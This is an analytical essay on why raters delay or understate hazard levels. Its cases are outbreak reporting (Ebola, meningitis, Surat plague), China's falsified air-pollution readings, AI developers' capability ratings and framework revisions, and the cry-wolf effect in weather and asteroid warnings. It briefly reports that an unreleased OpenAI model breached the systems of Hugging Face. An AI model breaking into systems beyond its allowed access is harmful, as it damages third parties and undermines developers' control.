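In the 2014 West African Ebola epidemic, more than four months passed between the first report and the PHEIC declaration on 8 August, which makes it possible to tell whether governments reacted to the declaration or to the disease itself. Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, found that 44 of 194 states imposed visa restrictions, flight bans or similar barriers that WHO had advised against. Only Gambia and Bahrain did so before the declaration, and almost half of the 44 did so in the two weeks after it.

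The number of states imposing barriers each day was not significantly related to the number of cases or deaths. With cases held constant, about 1.3 more states a day imposed barriers in those two weeks than at other times. This difference remained when Worsnop controlled for press coverage. A second wave of barriers came in mid-October, after a nurse in the United States caught the disease from a patient, so events other than a declaration can also prompt barriers.

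This evidence comes from a single epidemic, and something other than the declaration could have alarmed governments in early August. Spain confirmed continental Europe's first case the day before the declaration. However, WHO's meetings had begun before Spain confirmed the case, and richer countries were no more likely than others to impose barriers in the two weeks, so fear in rich countries is less likely to have caused both the declaration and the barriers.

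A state that expects such barriers has a reason to keep quiet about an outbreak. Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* (2019) tests this using data on how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, and finds evidence that unwillingness to report, not only weak surveillance, caused delays. These causes are hard to tell apart in a single case, because a state hiding an outbreak could blame its laboratories for the delay. The Democratic Republic of the Congo could truthfully give that explanation in 2026.

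### When the cost of reporting changed

Meningitis in Africa is a better test, because the consequences of reporting it changed twice. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, studied reports to WHO from 54 countries. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated. The vaccine cost $55, too much for many travellers, and Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on people from countries where the disease was common. Reporting an outbreak could therefore make the pilgrimage harder for a country's citizens. From 1996, reporting brought a benefit, because an international group began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that showed their weekly cases had passed an epidemic threshold.

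Relative to the earlier trend, the share of countries reporting any meningitis fell by 5.0 percentage points a year under the Saudi rules, or nearly three countries out of 54. Under the vaccine scheme it rose by 6.2 points a year. Reporting of measles, which neither change covered, did not shift significantly. Compared with measles reporting, the fall in meningitis reporting was smaller, at 3.4 points a year, and only marginally significant, while the rise was 6.6 points a year and clearly significant. The evidence that a reward encouraged reporting is therefore stronger than the evidence that a cost discouraged it.

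Most of the fall in reports occurred outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries with a history of large outbreaks. Nobody would have believed a country in the belt that suddenly reported no cases, but a country with few past cases could stay silent without arousing suspicion. This fits the theory of disclosure, in which silence protects only those who could plausibly have nothing to report. The pattern also counts against the possibility that vaccination had reduced the disease, since reports should then have fallen in the belt too.

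The vaccine scheme also introduced a standard reporting method, which could explain some of the increase. Laxminarayan and colleagues doubt that it accounts for the whole increase, because better methods should have helped most in the belt, and the increase was larger elsewhere. Their data show only whether a country reported any cases in a year, so they can't be used to measure how many weeks late a report was.

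### Plague in Surat

An early warning can harm the country that issues it, as India found in 1994. On 20 September a hospital in Surat admitted seven patients with pneumonia-like symptoms, and two died within a day. Officials could announce plague immediately or wait a week for laboratory confirmation, and they chose to announce it. *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* (Cash and Narasimhan, 2000) reports that as many as 500,000 people then fled the area and that other countries imposed restrictions, although WHO had asked them not to. Countries across Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean stopped flights, four states stopped importing Indian food, and Italy embargoed all Indian goods.

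Most estimates put India's losses from the plague outbreak at more than $2 billion. Officials counted 876 cases and 52 deaths using a broad list of symptoms, but a WHO team found only a limited outbreak. An Indian institute later reported that no case met WHO's laboratory standard. The Los Angeles Times' *India Plague Epidemic Called 'Limited Outbreak'* reported that some countries were still enforcing restrictions when the WHO team announced its findings. Peru and Vietnam each confirmed more plague cases than India in 1993 and 1994, but no country restricted trade or travel with them.

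Laboratory confirmation does not protect a country from damage, although India might have avoided some by waiting for it. Peru confirmed cholera in the laboratory in 1991, and Cash and Narasimhan cite an estimate that it lost more than $770 million in trade that year. A health official could conclude from these two cases that raising an alarm is ruinous if it is false and not much better if it is correct. Both estimates are rough, and the Indian figure includes lost tourism revenue, which no change to government policy would fully prevent. Cash and Narasimhan expected other countries to become more reluctant to report, but did not test this.

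### China's blue-sky days

Chinese cities used to measure their own air pollution and report it as an Air Pollution Index. A day with an index of 100 or less counted as a "blue-sky day", and the central government considered the number of such days when it evaluated local officials. An index of 101 instead of 100 therefore meant one fewer day in an official's favor.

Without manipulation, pollution readings just below 100 should be about as common as readings just above it. The environmental consultant Steven Andrews found that Chengdu had 52 days just below 100 in 2007 and none just above it, according to TIME's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*. Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, tested daily data from 2001 to 2010 for a sudden break at 100 and found dubious readings in about half of the cities. These tended to occur on days when an anomaly was hardest to detect.

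Much of the manipulation may have been small adjustments on borderline days. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution Data*, estimated that Beijing manipulated between 4% and 16.8% of its reported blue-sky days, depending on the year. In a year with 250 reported blue-sky days, that would be 10 to 42 days. But a test for bunching near the blue-sky cutoff cannot detect an official who reports a reading of 150 as 120.

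The change to automatic monitoring revealed a much larger gap. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) covers 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities, most of which switched between 2012 and 2014. The equipment for measuring PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, stayed the same, but readings now went to the central government in real time, so local officials could no longer leave out the dirtiest hours or write down a lower number.

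Reported PM10 rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre immediately after automation, and the increase lasted. The average after automation was 99.5, so the official figures had been missing roughly a third of the pollution. Satellite measurements showed no jump at the time of the change, which suggests that the air had not become dirtier. The researchers examined 74 cities separately and found statistically significant under-reporting in 33. It tended to be worse in poorer cities and in those with the dirtiest air.

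Some of the increase may have come from fuller records, because stations now needed at least 20 hours of data a day instead of 12. Cities could also automate before their deadline, perhaps in a season when cleaner air would hide the increase. Greenstone and colleagues therefore separately examined the cities that automated on the deadline.

None of these studies compares cities whose officials had targets with cities whose officials had none, so they cannot separate the effect of the targets from that of other motives, such as avoiding complaints from residents. They do show that officials with a reason to report low numbers often did so while they controlled the data.

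The false numbers also affected people's behaviour. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply after automation and stayed high, although the government was also telling the public more about pollution at the time. The United States embassy in Beijing, an outside rater, had helped prompt the reform by publishing hourly readings of finer particles from 2008. Those readings led the public to doubt the official figures, which were typically lower.

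### Paying for a Critical rating

OpenAI's rating of its model Astra is the clearest case of a developer accepting a rating that brings heavy obligations. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the rating, its first at that level. To meet the definition, a model must be able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

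The burden on OpenAI was substantial. It had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored. Only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

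This counts against the idea that developers will never assign a level that burdens them, but OpenAI would have faced some of these burdens without the rating. Another of its unreleased models had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI cited that breach as a second reason for slowing down. The possible Critical rating led specifically to the strictest security and to extra monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

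### Changing the threshold instead of the rating

A developer that wants to avoid an obligation need not under-rate its model, because it can revise the policy. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have done so as their models improved:

| Date | Policy | Change | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Tests every six months instead of every three | To avoid rushed, lower-quality tests |
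| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Models at the High level may be released with safeguards; persuasion is no longer a tracked risk | To focus on the risks that matter most and rely on real-world safeguards |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | The stricter security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Described as a minor revision |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Regular risk reports and published safety goals become central, and fixed conditions for release largely disappear | To keep what worked and improve transparency and accountability |
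| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | The threshold for automated research refers to a doubling of AI progress, not of researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To match the threat of concern more closely |

Fortune (2025) reported that, before its 2025 change, OpenAI had ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". That limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do without them, so this part of the change loosens the rules less than it seems to. A more significant change is that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, which means a rival's decision could weaken OpenAI's own obligation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary,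 called the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and found it very unclear how much assurance the safeguards had to provide.

The timing of two of Anthropic's revisions invites suspicion. Version 2.2 narrowed the stricter security standard eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to require it. Before version 2.2, the standard explicitly excluded only insiders compromised by a highly sophisticated state.

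Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came two weeks after the company wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research. Under the old policy, Anthropic could release a model that had crossed a threshold only after putting matching safeguards in place. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the company has basically given up hard commitments in favour of arguments it itself finds reasonable, and that it had already changed some requirements "when inconvenient".

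GovAI, a research organisation, was more sympathetic. It thought being honest about constraints was better than retaining commitments a company would not follow, and it valued the new risk reports. But it worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Suspicious timing is weak evidence by itself, because a developer learns whether a threshold makes sense mainly when a model approaches it, and even an honest developer would revise its policy then. The direction of the changes is more informative. Some of Anthropic's revisions made the policy stricter, including one in March 2025 that added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and one in April 2026 that let its trust request outside reviews. But the two revisions that most directly changed what Anthropic must do when a model crosses a threshold, versions 2.2 and 3.0, both reduced the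 obligation.

Version 3.1 also settled on the more demanding reading of the research threshold, which requires AI to double the pace of progress and not just researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity would probably less than double the pace, because progress also depends on computing power. In August Anthropic judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace. It might have had to reach a different conclusion under the productivity reading, though it maintains that it never intended that reading.

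These revisions make ratings harder to compare over time. A model "below the threshold" in 2026 may be more dangerous than one above it in 2025, yet neither would count as under-rated under the policy in force at the time. Nuclear operators cannot revise INES on their own, because experts from many countries have to agree on changes. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI is also rewriting its framework now that a model has reached the top level. The company describes the new approach as extending beyond the current framework. Developers could show whether a revision had changed a model's rating by reporting results under both the old and new criteria for a year or so.

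Mowshowitz credits Anthropic's original policy, whose obligations the company later relaxed, with somewhat stronger safeguards and with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write policies of their own. If crossing a threshold had carried no obligations, Anthropic would have had less reason to have safeguards ready when Claude Opus 4 needed them.

### Making a high level less costly

Rewarding early reports has the best evidence. The meningitis scheme worked partly because vaccine is valuable mainly to a country that has an outbreak, and because applicants had to document their cases. Money would tempt a country with no outbreak more than vaccine would. Cash and Narasimhan suggested a fund, run by the World Trade Organization on WHO's advice, to help countries that lose money after an outbreak. The fund would need to be large, since India's estimated loss in 1994 was almost 600 times the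 $3.4 million that WHO released from its emergency fund for the 2026 Ebola response.

An intermediate alert below a PHEIC might let WHO warn governments sooner without provoking as many bans. Reformers proposed one after the West African epidemic, but Worsnop doubts that it would help, because any WHO announcement about a serious outbreak might provoke some states, and the bans would still come when WHO later declared a PHEIC. But Worsnop also notes a lack of trade and travel barriers against countries with MERS, which WHO never declared a PHEIC. This suggests that governments pay attention to the label and might react less to a milder one. Nobody has tested this, because when states added a new level in 2024, they placed it above the PHEIC.

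Separating the rating from the decision on action works only if others respect the separation. Dozens of governments imposed bans against WHO's advice in both 2009 and 2014. WHO has the authority to name such governments but did not in either case. It counted 47 states that imposed excessive measures over Ebola, and an official told Worsnop that it did not plan to publish the list. Because WHO relies on its members for money and cooperation, Worsnop thinks naming them is less realistic than persuading the public that travel bans do little to stop a disease, which would make the bans less attractive to politicians.

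For AI, separation would mean that the people who judge a model's abilities are not responsible for its release date. At Anthropic, the same two people currently approve the risk assessment and decide how it affects the model's release.

Automatic measurement keeps raters from understating a number while leaving the obligation unchanged. It suits hazards that instruments can measure directly, such as particles in the air, though even there the Chinese press has reported people spraying water in front of monitors. It is less dependable in a nuclear accident, which can destroy the instruments, as happened at Fukushima. AI developers could have an outside system record every test and its result, just as China's stations report every reading. Someone would still have to decide whether those results amount to "meaningful" help with a weapon.

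## Do people stop believing hazard ratings that are later lowered?

Raters have reason to delay assigning a high level, both to avoid costly obligations and to protect their reputations. If a warning is not followed by harm, people may trust the next warning less or do less about it. Researchers call this the false-alarm or cry-wolf effect. Most of the evidence comes from weather warnings and suggests that the effect is real under some conditions but smaller and less consistent than many forecasters fear.

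### When a correct warning comes to nothing

The United States National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect, whether or not forecasters had good reason to issue it.

An asteroid's estimated impact probability usually falls to zero, as it did for 2024 YR4, even when the estimate was correct. An estimate of 3% should fall to zero 97 times in 100. Ten asteroids that each had a 3% chance of impact would all miss about 74% of the time. If the true chance were only 0.3% each, all ten would miss about 97% of the time. A run of ten misses is therefore poor evidence that astronomers exaggerated the risk, although the public may see it as strong evidence.

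The same applies to any rater who acts on a low probability. In the earlier example, society wanted a high rating at a probability of 10%, so harm would follow only one in ten warnings issued at exactly that point. A lowered rating reveals an error only if the evidence did not support the original level, as with Brian Marsden's 1998 statement about the asteroid 1997 XF11.

Many people make a similar distinction. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked 804 Americans what a false alarm was. About 41% described a reasonable warning that did not come true, and 35% described a warning that nobody should have issued. Some in the second group blamed honest mistakes, such as a spotter misreading a cloud, but others thought forecasters had lied. Another 7% thought of siren tests or malfunctions, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false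 alarm.

### Cancelled shocks and icy roads

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect of cancelled warnings by threatening volunteers with an electric shock, cancelling it, and then threatening them again. *Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984) examines both their fear and what they did to protect themselves. In one version, volunteers received three successive warnings and had three minutes to act. Breznitz noted that most of those who protected themselves did so immediately after the first warning. If people outside the laboratory behave the same way, a more urgent second warning may not persuade many of those who ignored the first.

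LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, gave students a task closer to a public warning. Each student decided on 60 winter nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile if the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer advised most of the students, and the researchers varied how high the chance had to be before it recommended salting. The analysis covered 354 students, including some who received no advice:

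| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salting | Nights it advised salting | False alarms, as a share of that advice | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Average trust, from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 |

Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, which is the cry-wolf effect, but most of the gain came from dropping the setting that warned most readily. Raising the setting from 20% to 40% added only 0.13 points of trust, and the computer then missed nine more freezing nights. Students were also less inclined to follow the advice at 40% than at 20%, even though they trusted it slightly more.

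Stating the probability helped more than cutting false alarms did. Students who saw the chance of freezing alongside the advice trusted it more, followed it more often and made better decisions. In a related experiment, explaining how the computer arrived at its advice brought no such improvement. The false-alarm rates varied only between 53% and 68%, so the experiment could not show what happens when false alarms are rare.

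Lost trust can also persist. In another road-salting experiment, students who saw a set of fairly accurate forecasts first rated their trust in it at 2.86 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.36 among students who had just seen a run of worse forecasts.

### Revised and disputed forecasts

A hazard rating often changes before anyone knows the outcome. The IAEA warns that changing a provisional INES rating in either direction harms trust, but bases this on officials' experience. Burgeno and Joslyn measured the harm for snow forecasts in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*. The analysis of their first experiment included 363 students, who each saw forecasts two days and one day before a possible snowstorm, decided whether schools should close, and then learned how much snow had fallen.

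On a six-point scale, average trust was 3.21 when the two forecasts matched and 3.07 when they differed. It was 3.35 when the second forecast proved right and 2.93 when it proved wrong. Revising a forecast therefore lowered trust by 0.14 points, and being wrong lowered it by 0.42. The comparison slightly favours revision, because some revisions were only one inch while every error was two inches. In two further experiments, being wrong still reduced trust more than revising did in most comparisons. The researchers advise forecasters not to sacrifice accuracy for consistency.

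This supports the IAEA's view that revisions have a downside, but it does not support keeping a level that new evidence contradicts. Keeping it avoids a small loss of trust now but risks a larger one when the facts come out.

Open disagreement between raters may do even less harm. Su, Burgeno and Joslyn gave 349 students a similar task in *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*, but showed them two forecasts from different providers at once. Disagreement between the providers did not significantly reduce trust, whereas inaccuracy lowered it from 3.51 to 2.40. Students who saw conflicting forecasts also thought the outcome was more uncertain and made more cautious decisions. That is a sensible reaction to a dispute like the one between the French and Japanese regulators over Fukushima, although the students had no reason to suspect either provider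 of protecting an industry.

### Tornado warnings

Roughly three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the share varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms, other things being equal. A rise of one standard deviation in that share went with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more injuries.

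This evidence is valuable mainly because it covers deaths, which matter more than opinions about forecasters. But casualty records do not show whether the victims had heard a warning, or whether they ignored it because of earlier false alarms. Places with many false alarms might also differ in some other way that the researchers could not control for.

Surveys can ask people what they did, but two of the largest disagree. Trainor and colleagues telephoned households within a few weeks of a tornado or a tornado warning. Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four online surveys in the south-eastern United States. Each team compared people's answers with the official false-alarm ratio in their county. The odds in this table are worked out from their published estimates:

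| | Telephone survey, 2008–2010 | Online surveys, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 804, after 17 weather events | About 4,050, in 12 states |
| Action they reported | Response to one recent event | Response to a past tornado alert |
| Change in the odds of acting if the county's ratio was 10 points higher | 18% lower | 3–6% higher, but not significantly different from no change |
| Change in the odds if the person *believed* the ratio was 10 points higher | Not significant | 8% higher |

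If half the people in a county normally acted on a warning, an 18% fall in the odds would reduce that share to about 45%. Sheltering fell more steeply than other kinds of action, such as looking for more information.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Judging by their published significance levels, the online surveys are consistent with a fall in the odds of at most about 6%, a third of the telephone estimate. But the telephone estimate is less certain than you would expect from a sample of 804, because everyone interviewed after a given event had the same county ratio, so the researchers had only 17 ratios to compare. They also included the year of the event itself in the ratio, and two of the 17 events were false alarms, when people may have done less because the sky looked less threatening. Only about 11% of the sampled households took part, all on landlines.

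The online surveys have different weaknesses. Respondents had to remember what they did after an alert that might have been long before. Counties' false-alarm ratios also averaged about 87%, which left few respondents with reliable warnings for comparison. In the surveys, people who thought there had been more false alarms took more protective action, but this may be because people who follow every warning closely notice more false alarms and are readier to take shelter.

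In both surveys, people had little idea how often their local warnings were wrong. This complicates the "cry wolf" explanation, in which people ignore warnings because so many have been false. In the telephone survey, 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. Online respondents guessed on average that 39% of warnings were false, and their guesses did not correlate with the actual figures for their counties. If false alarms do change behaviour, it is probably not because people keep count, but for some other reason, such as the memory of one wasted evening in the cellar.

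False alarms do not necessarily annoy people, either. In the online surveys, 58% of respondents agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions after a false alarm, while 44% said they would be more critical. Respondents reported far more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. The questions were about hypothetical behaviour, so people might not act as they said they would.

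Missed events also damage trust. Lim and colleagues summarise a 2015 study by Joseph Ripberger and co-authors, which found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered people's trust in the National Weather Service and their intention to respond next time. That study also measured intended rather than actual responses. Still, a rater who waits for certainty to protect public trust should consider how much trust a missed event would destroy.

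### Two asteroids that missed

The best-known lowered ratings are for asteroids. In December 2004, Apophis reached Level 4 on the Torino scale, the highest any object has had. Its chance of hitting Earth in 2029 peaked at 2.7% according to Borzych, or about 3% according to ESA, before images from earlier that year ruled the impact out. The peak came on 27 December, a day after the Indian Ocean tsunami. The tsunami dominated the news, so Apophis is a poor test of how the public reacts to a lowered rating.

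The 2024 YR4 episode had a much larger audience, and the estimated probability of impact rose for weeks before it collapsed. *When probabilities change*, a set of experiments on climate forecasts, found that people take a revised probability as the start of a trend, so if an event has become more likely, they expect the next forecast to raise its probability again. But if a probability is accurate, the next estimate will on average equal it. Someone who watched the risk climb from 1.3% to 3.1% could reasonably have felt misled a week later, even though each figure was sound.

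Some communicators prepared readers for this. The Planetary Society published *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?* (Howells, 2025) on its website on 30 January 2025, nearly three weeks before the odds peaked. The article quoted the society's chief scientist, Bruce Betts, as saying that the odds often "go up before they drop to zero", and gave the probability as well as the Torino level. LeClerc and Joslyn's results suggest that publishing the probability helps to preserve trust. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) likewise advises that openness from agencies can reduce scepticism.

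Press coverage cannot show whether trust fell after either downgrade. Measuring that would require surveying the public with the same questions before and after. The tornado findings also may not apply to asteroids, because people are expected to take shelter during a tornado warning, whereas the public did not need to do anything in response to Level 3. Public trust would face a much harder test if a country began evacuating a region and the asteroid then missed.

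### The 2009 influenza pandemic

Accusations of a false alarm hurt WHO far more in 2009 and 2010. A new H1N1 influenza virus (swine flu) appeared in Mexico and the United States in the spring of 2009. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared the first PHEIC on 25 April and on 11 June raised WHO's separate pandemic alert to Phase 6, its highest level. Governments bought large stocks of vaccine and antiviral drugs. Most patients turned out to have mild illness, and several countries had millions of unused doses left over.

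The virus had spread widely enough to meet the criteria for phase 6, which did not include severity. When Chan announced phase 6, she said she expected a pandemic of moderate severity. But many people took the highest level to mean the greatest danger. WHO had encouraged that reading by saying on one of its web pages that a pandemic causes "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". After staff removed the phrase in May 2009, critics accused WHO of changing its definition of a pandemic to fit a mild virus.

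WHO's secrecy made the accusation harder to answer. It withheld the names of almost all Emergency Committee members until the pandemic ended in August 2010, saying it wanted to protect them from outside pressure. In June 2010 the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that some experts behind WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had received money from companies that made influenza drugs and vaccines. WHO had not published those ties. The same month, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticised WHO's lack of openness and said governments had wasted public money on an exaggerated threat.

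Harvey Fineberg, who led the American Institute of Medicine, chaired the official review, which reported in May 2011. The reviewers found no evidence of malfeasance or of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. But they faulted WHO for keeping the committee's membership confidential, for handling possible conflicts of interest with too little openness, and for lacking a consistent measure of severity. Chan had convened the review under the IHR, so it was only partly independent, but its criticisms make it more credible than if it had simply cleared WHO.

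Later estimates also weaken the claim that the pandemic was a false alarm. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths by August 2010, but researchers later estimated that roughly 150,000 to 575,000 people died in the first year. That is comparable to seasonal influenza, although the victims were younger. The pandemic was real but milder than governments had prepared for, and a single level for spread could not also show severity.

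### Does it matter who lowers the rating?

People may suspect that a company lowering its own rating is hiding something, but that an outside body lowering one had exaggerated the hazard to begin with, as WHO discovered. None of the experiments and surveys described here tested this difference. The forecasters were either public weather services or invented companies, and none of them owned the hazard. Breznitz's experiments came closest, since the experimenter who issued the warning also controlled the shock, but this was true for every participant, so there was no independent rater for comparison.

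The telephone survey provides indirect evidence. People who trusted their local weather providers more thought that false alarms were less common. Trust may have made them more forgiving, or good experience with warnings may have made them more trusting. If trust made them more forgiving, the same downgrade would damage a distrusted operator's credibility more than a trusted regulator's, regardless of the evidence for it.

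Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could show people the same history of a rating that rises and then falls, and randomly vary whether they are told that the rater was the plant's operator, a national regulator or an international agency. They could then measure people's trust and their response to a second warning. Some participants should also see the evidence for the downgrade, because an operator may be able to dispel suspicion by publishing it. Outsiders would likewise have more reason to believe Anthropic if it returned its misalignment rating to "very low" and showed which evidence had improved.

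### Fear of crying wolf as a cause of delay

Weather forecasters sometimes let this fear affect their warnings. Burgeno and Joslyn describe a storm in October 2016, when forecasters in Washington State warned on a Wednesday of historic winds that Saturday. By late Friday the danger was clearly receding, but they did not immediately lower the forecast because they wanted to appear consistent and keep the public's trust. The extreme winds never came, and critics attacked the forecast as a gross exaggeration. The delay probably made the loss of trust worse.

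Trying to avoid false alarms may also have delayed tornado warnings. Lim and colleagues report that false alarms have become less common since 2012 as the National Weather Service tried harder to avoid them, but that forecasters also detected a smaller share of tornadoes and gave less notice. NBC Philadelphia reported that the share detected before touchdown fell from 75% to 58% within a few years. Its writer doubted that greater caution about issuing warnings was the cause, since about seven in ten warnings were still false.

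Kevin Simmons, one of the economists behind the casualty study, still saw merit in reducing false alarms when The Christian Science Monitor interviewed him for *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. But he and Sutter found that false alarms and warning times affected casualties by about the same amount, so the Weather Service could not expect to save lives by improving one at the expense of the other, such as by warning later to avoid false alarms. Better radar could both reduce false alarms and lengthen warning times.

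The threshold rule shows how fear of losing trust after a false alarm can delay a rating. Society's threshold in the earlier example was 0.10, with F = 1 and M = 9. A rater who expects to lose one unit of trust after a false alarm has F = 2 and a threshold of 0.18. If the odds of a serious hazard double every day, that rater acts one day later. A rater who also expects to lose one unit of trust after a miss has M = 10 and a threshold of 0.17, so the delay is slightly shorter. Raters who consider only the trust they would lose after a false alarm will therefore wait too long even to protect their own reputation.

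There is less evidence that the fear of people ignoring the next warning delayed the ratings of nuclear accidents and outbreaks. Japanese officials in March 2011 had a different worry, which was alarming the public. Chan, who had been through the influenza controversy, was still Director-General when WHO responded slowly to Ebola in West Africa in 2014. The earlier criticism had evidently not made her unwilling to declare an emergency, since she had already declared one over polio that May, but it may have made her more careful about a disease whose spread she could still hope to contain.
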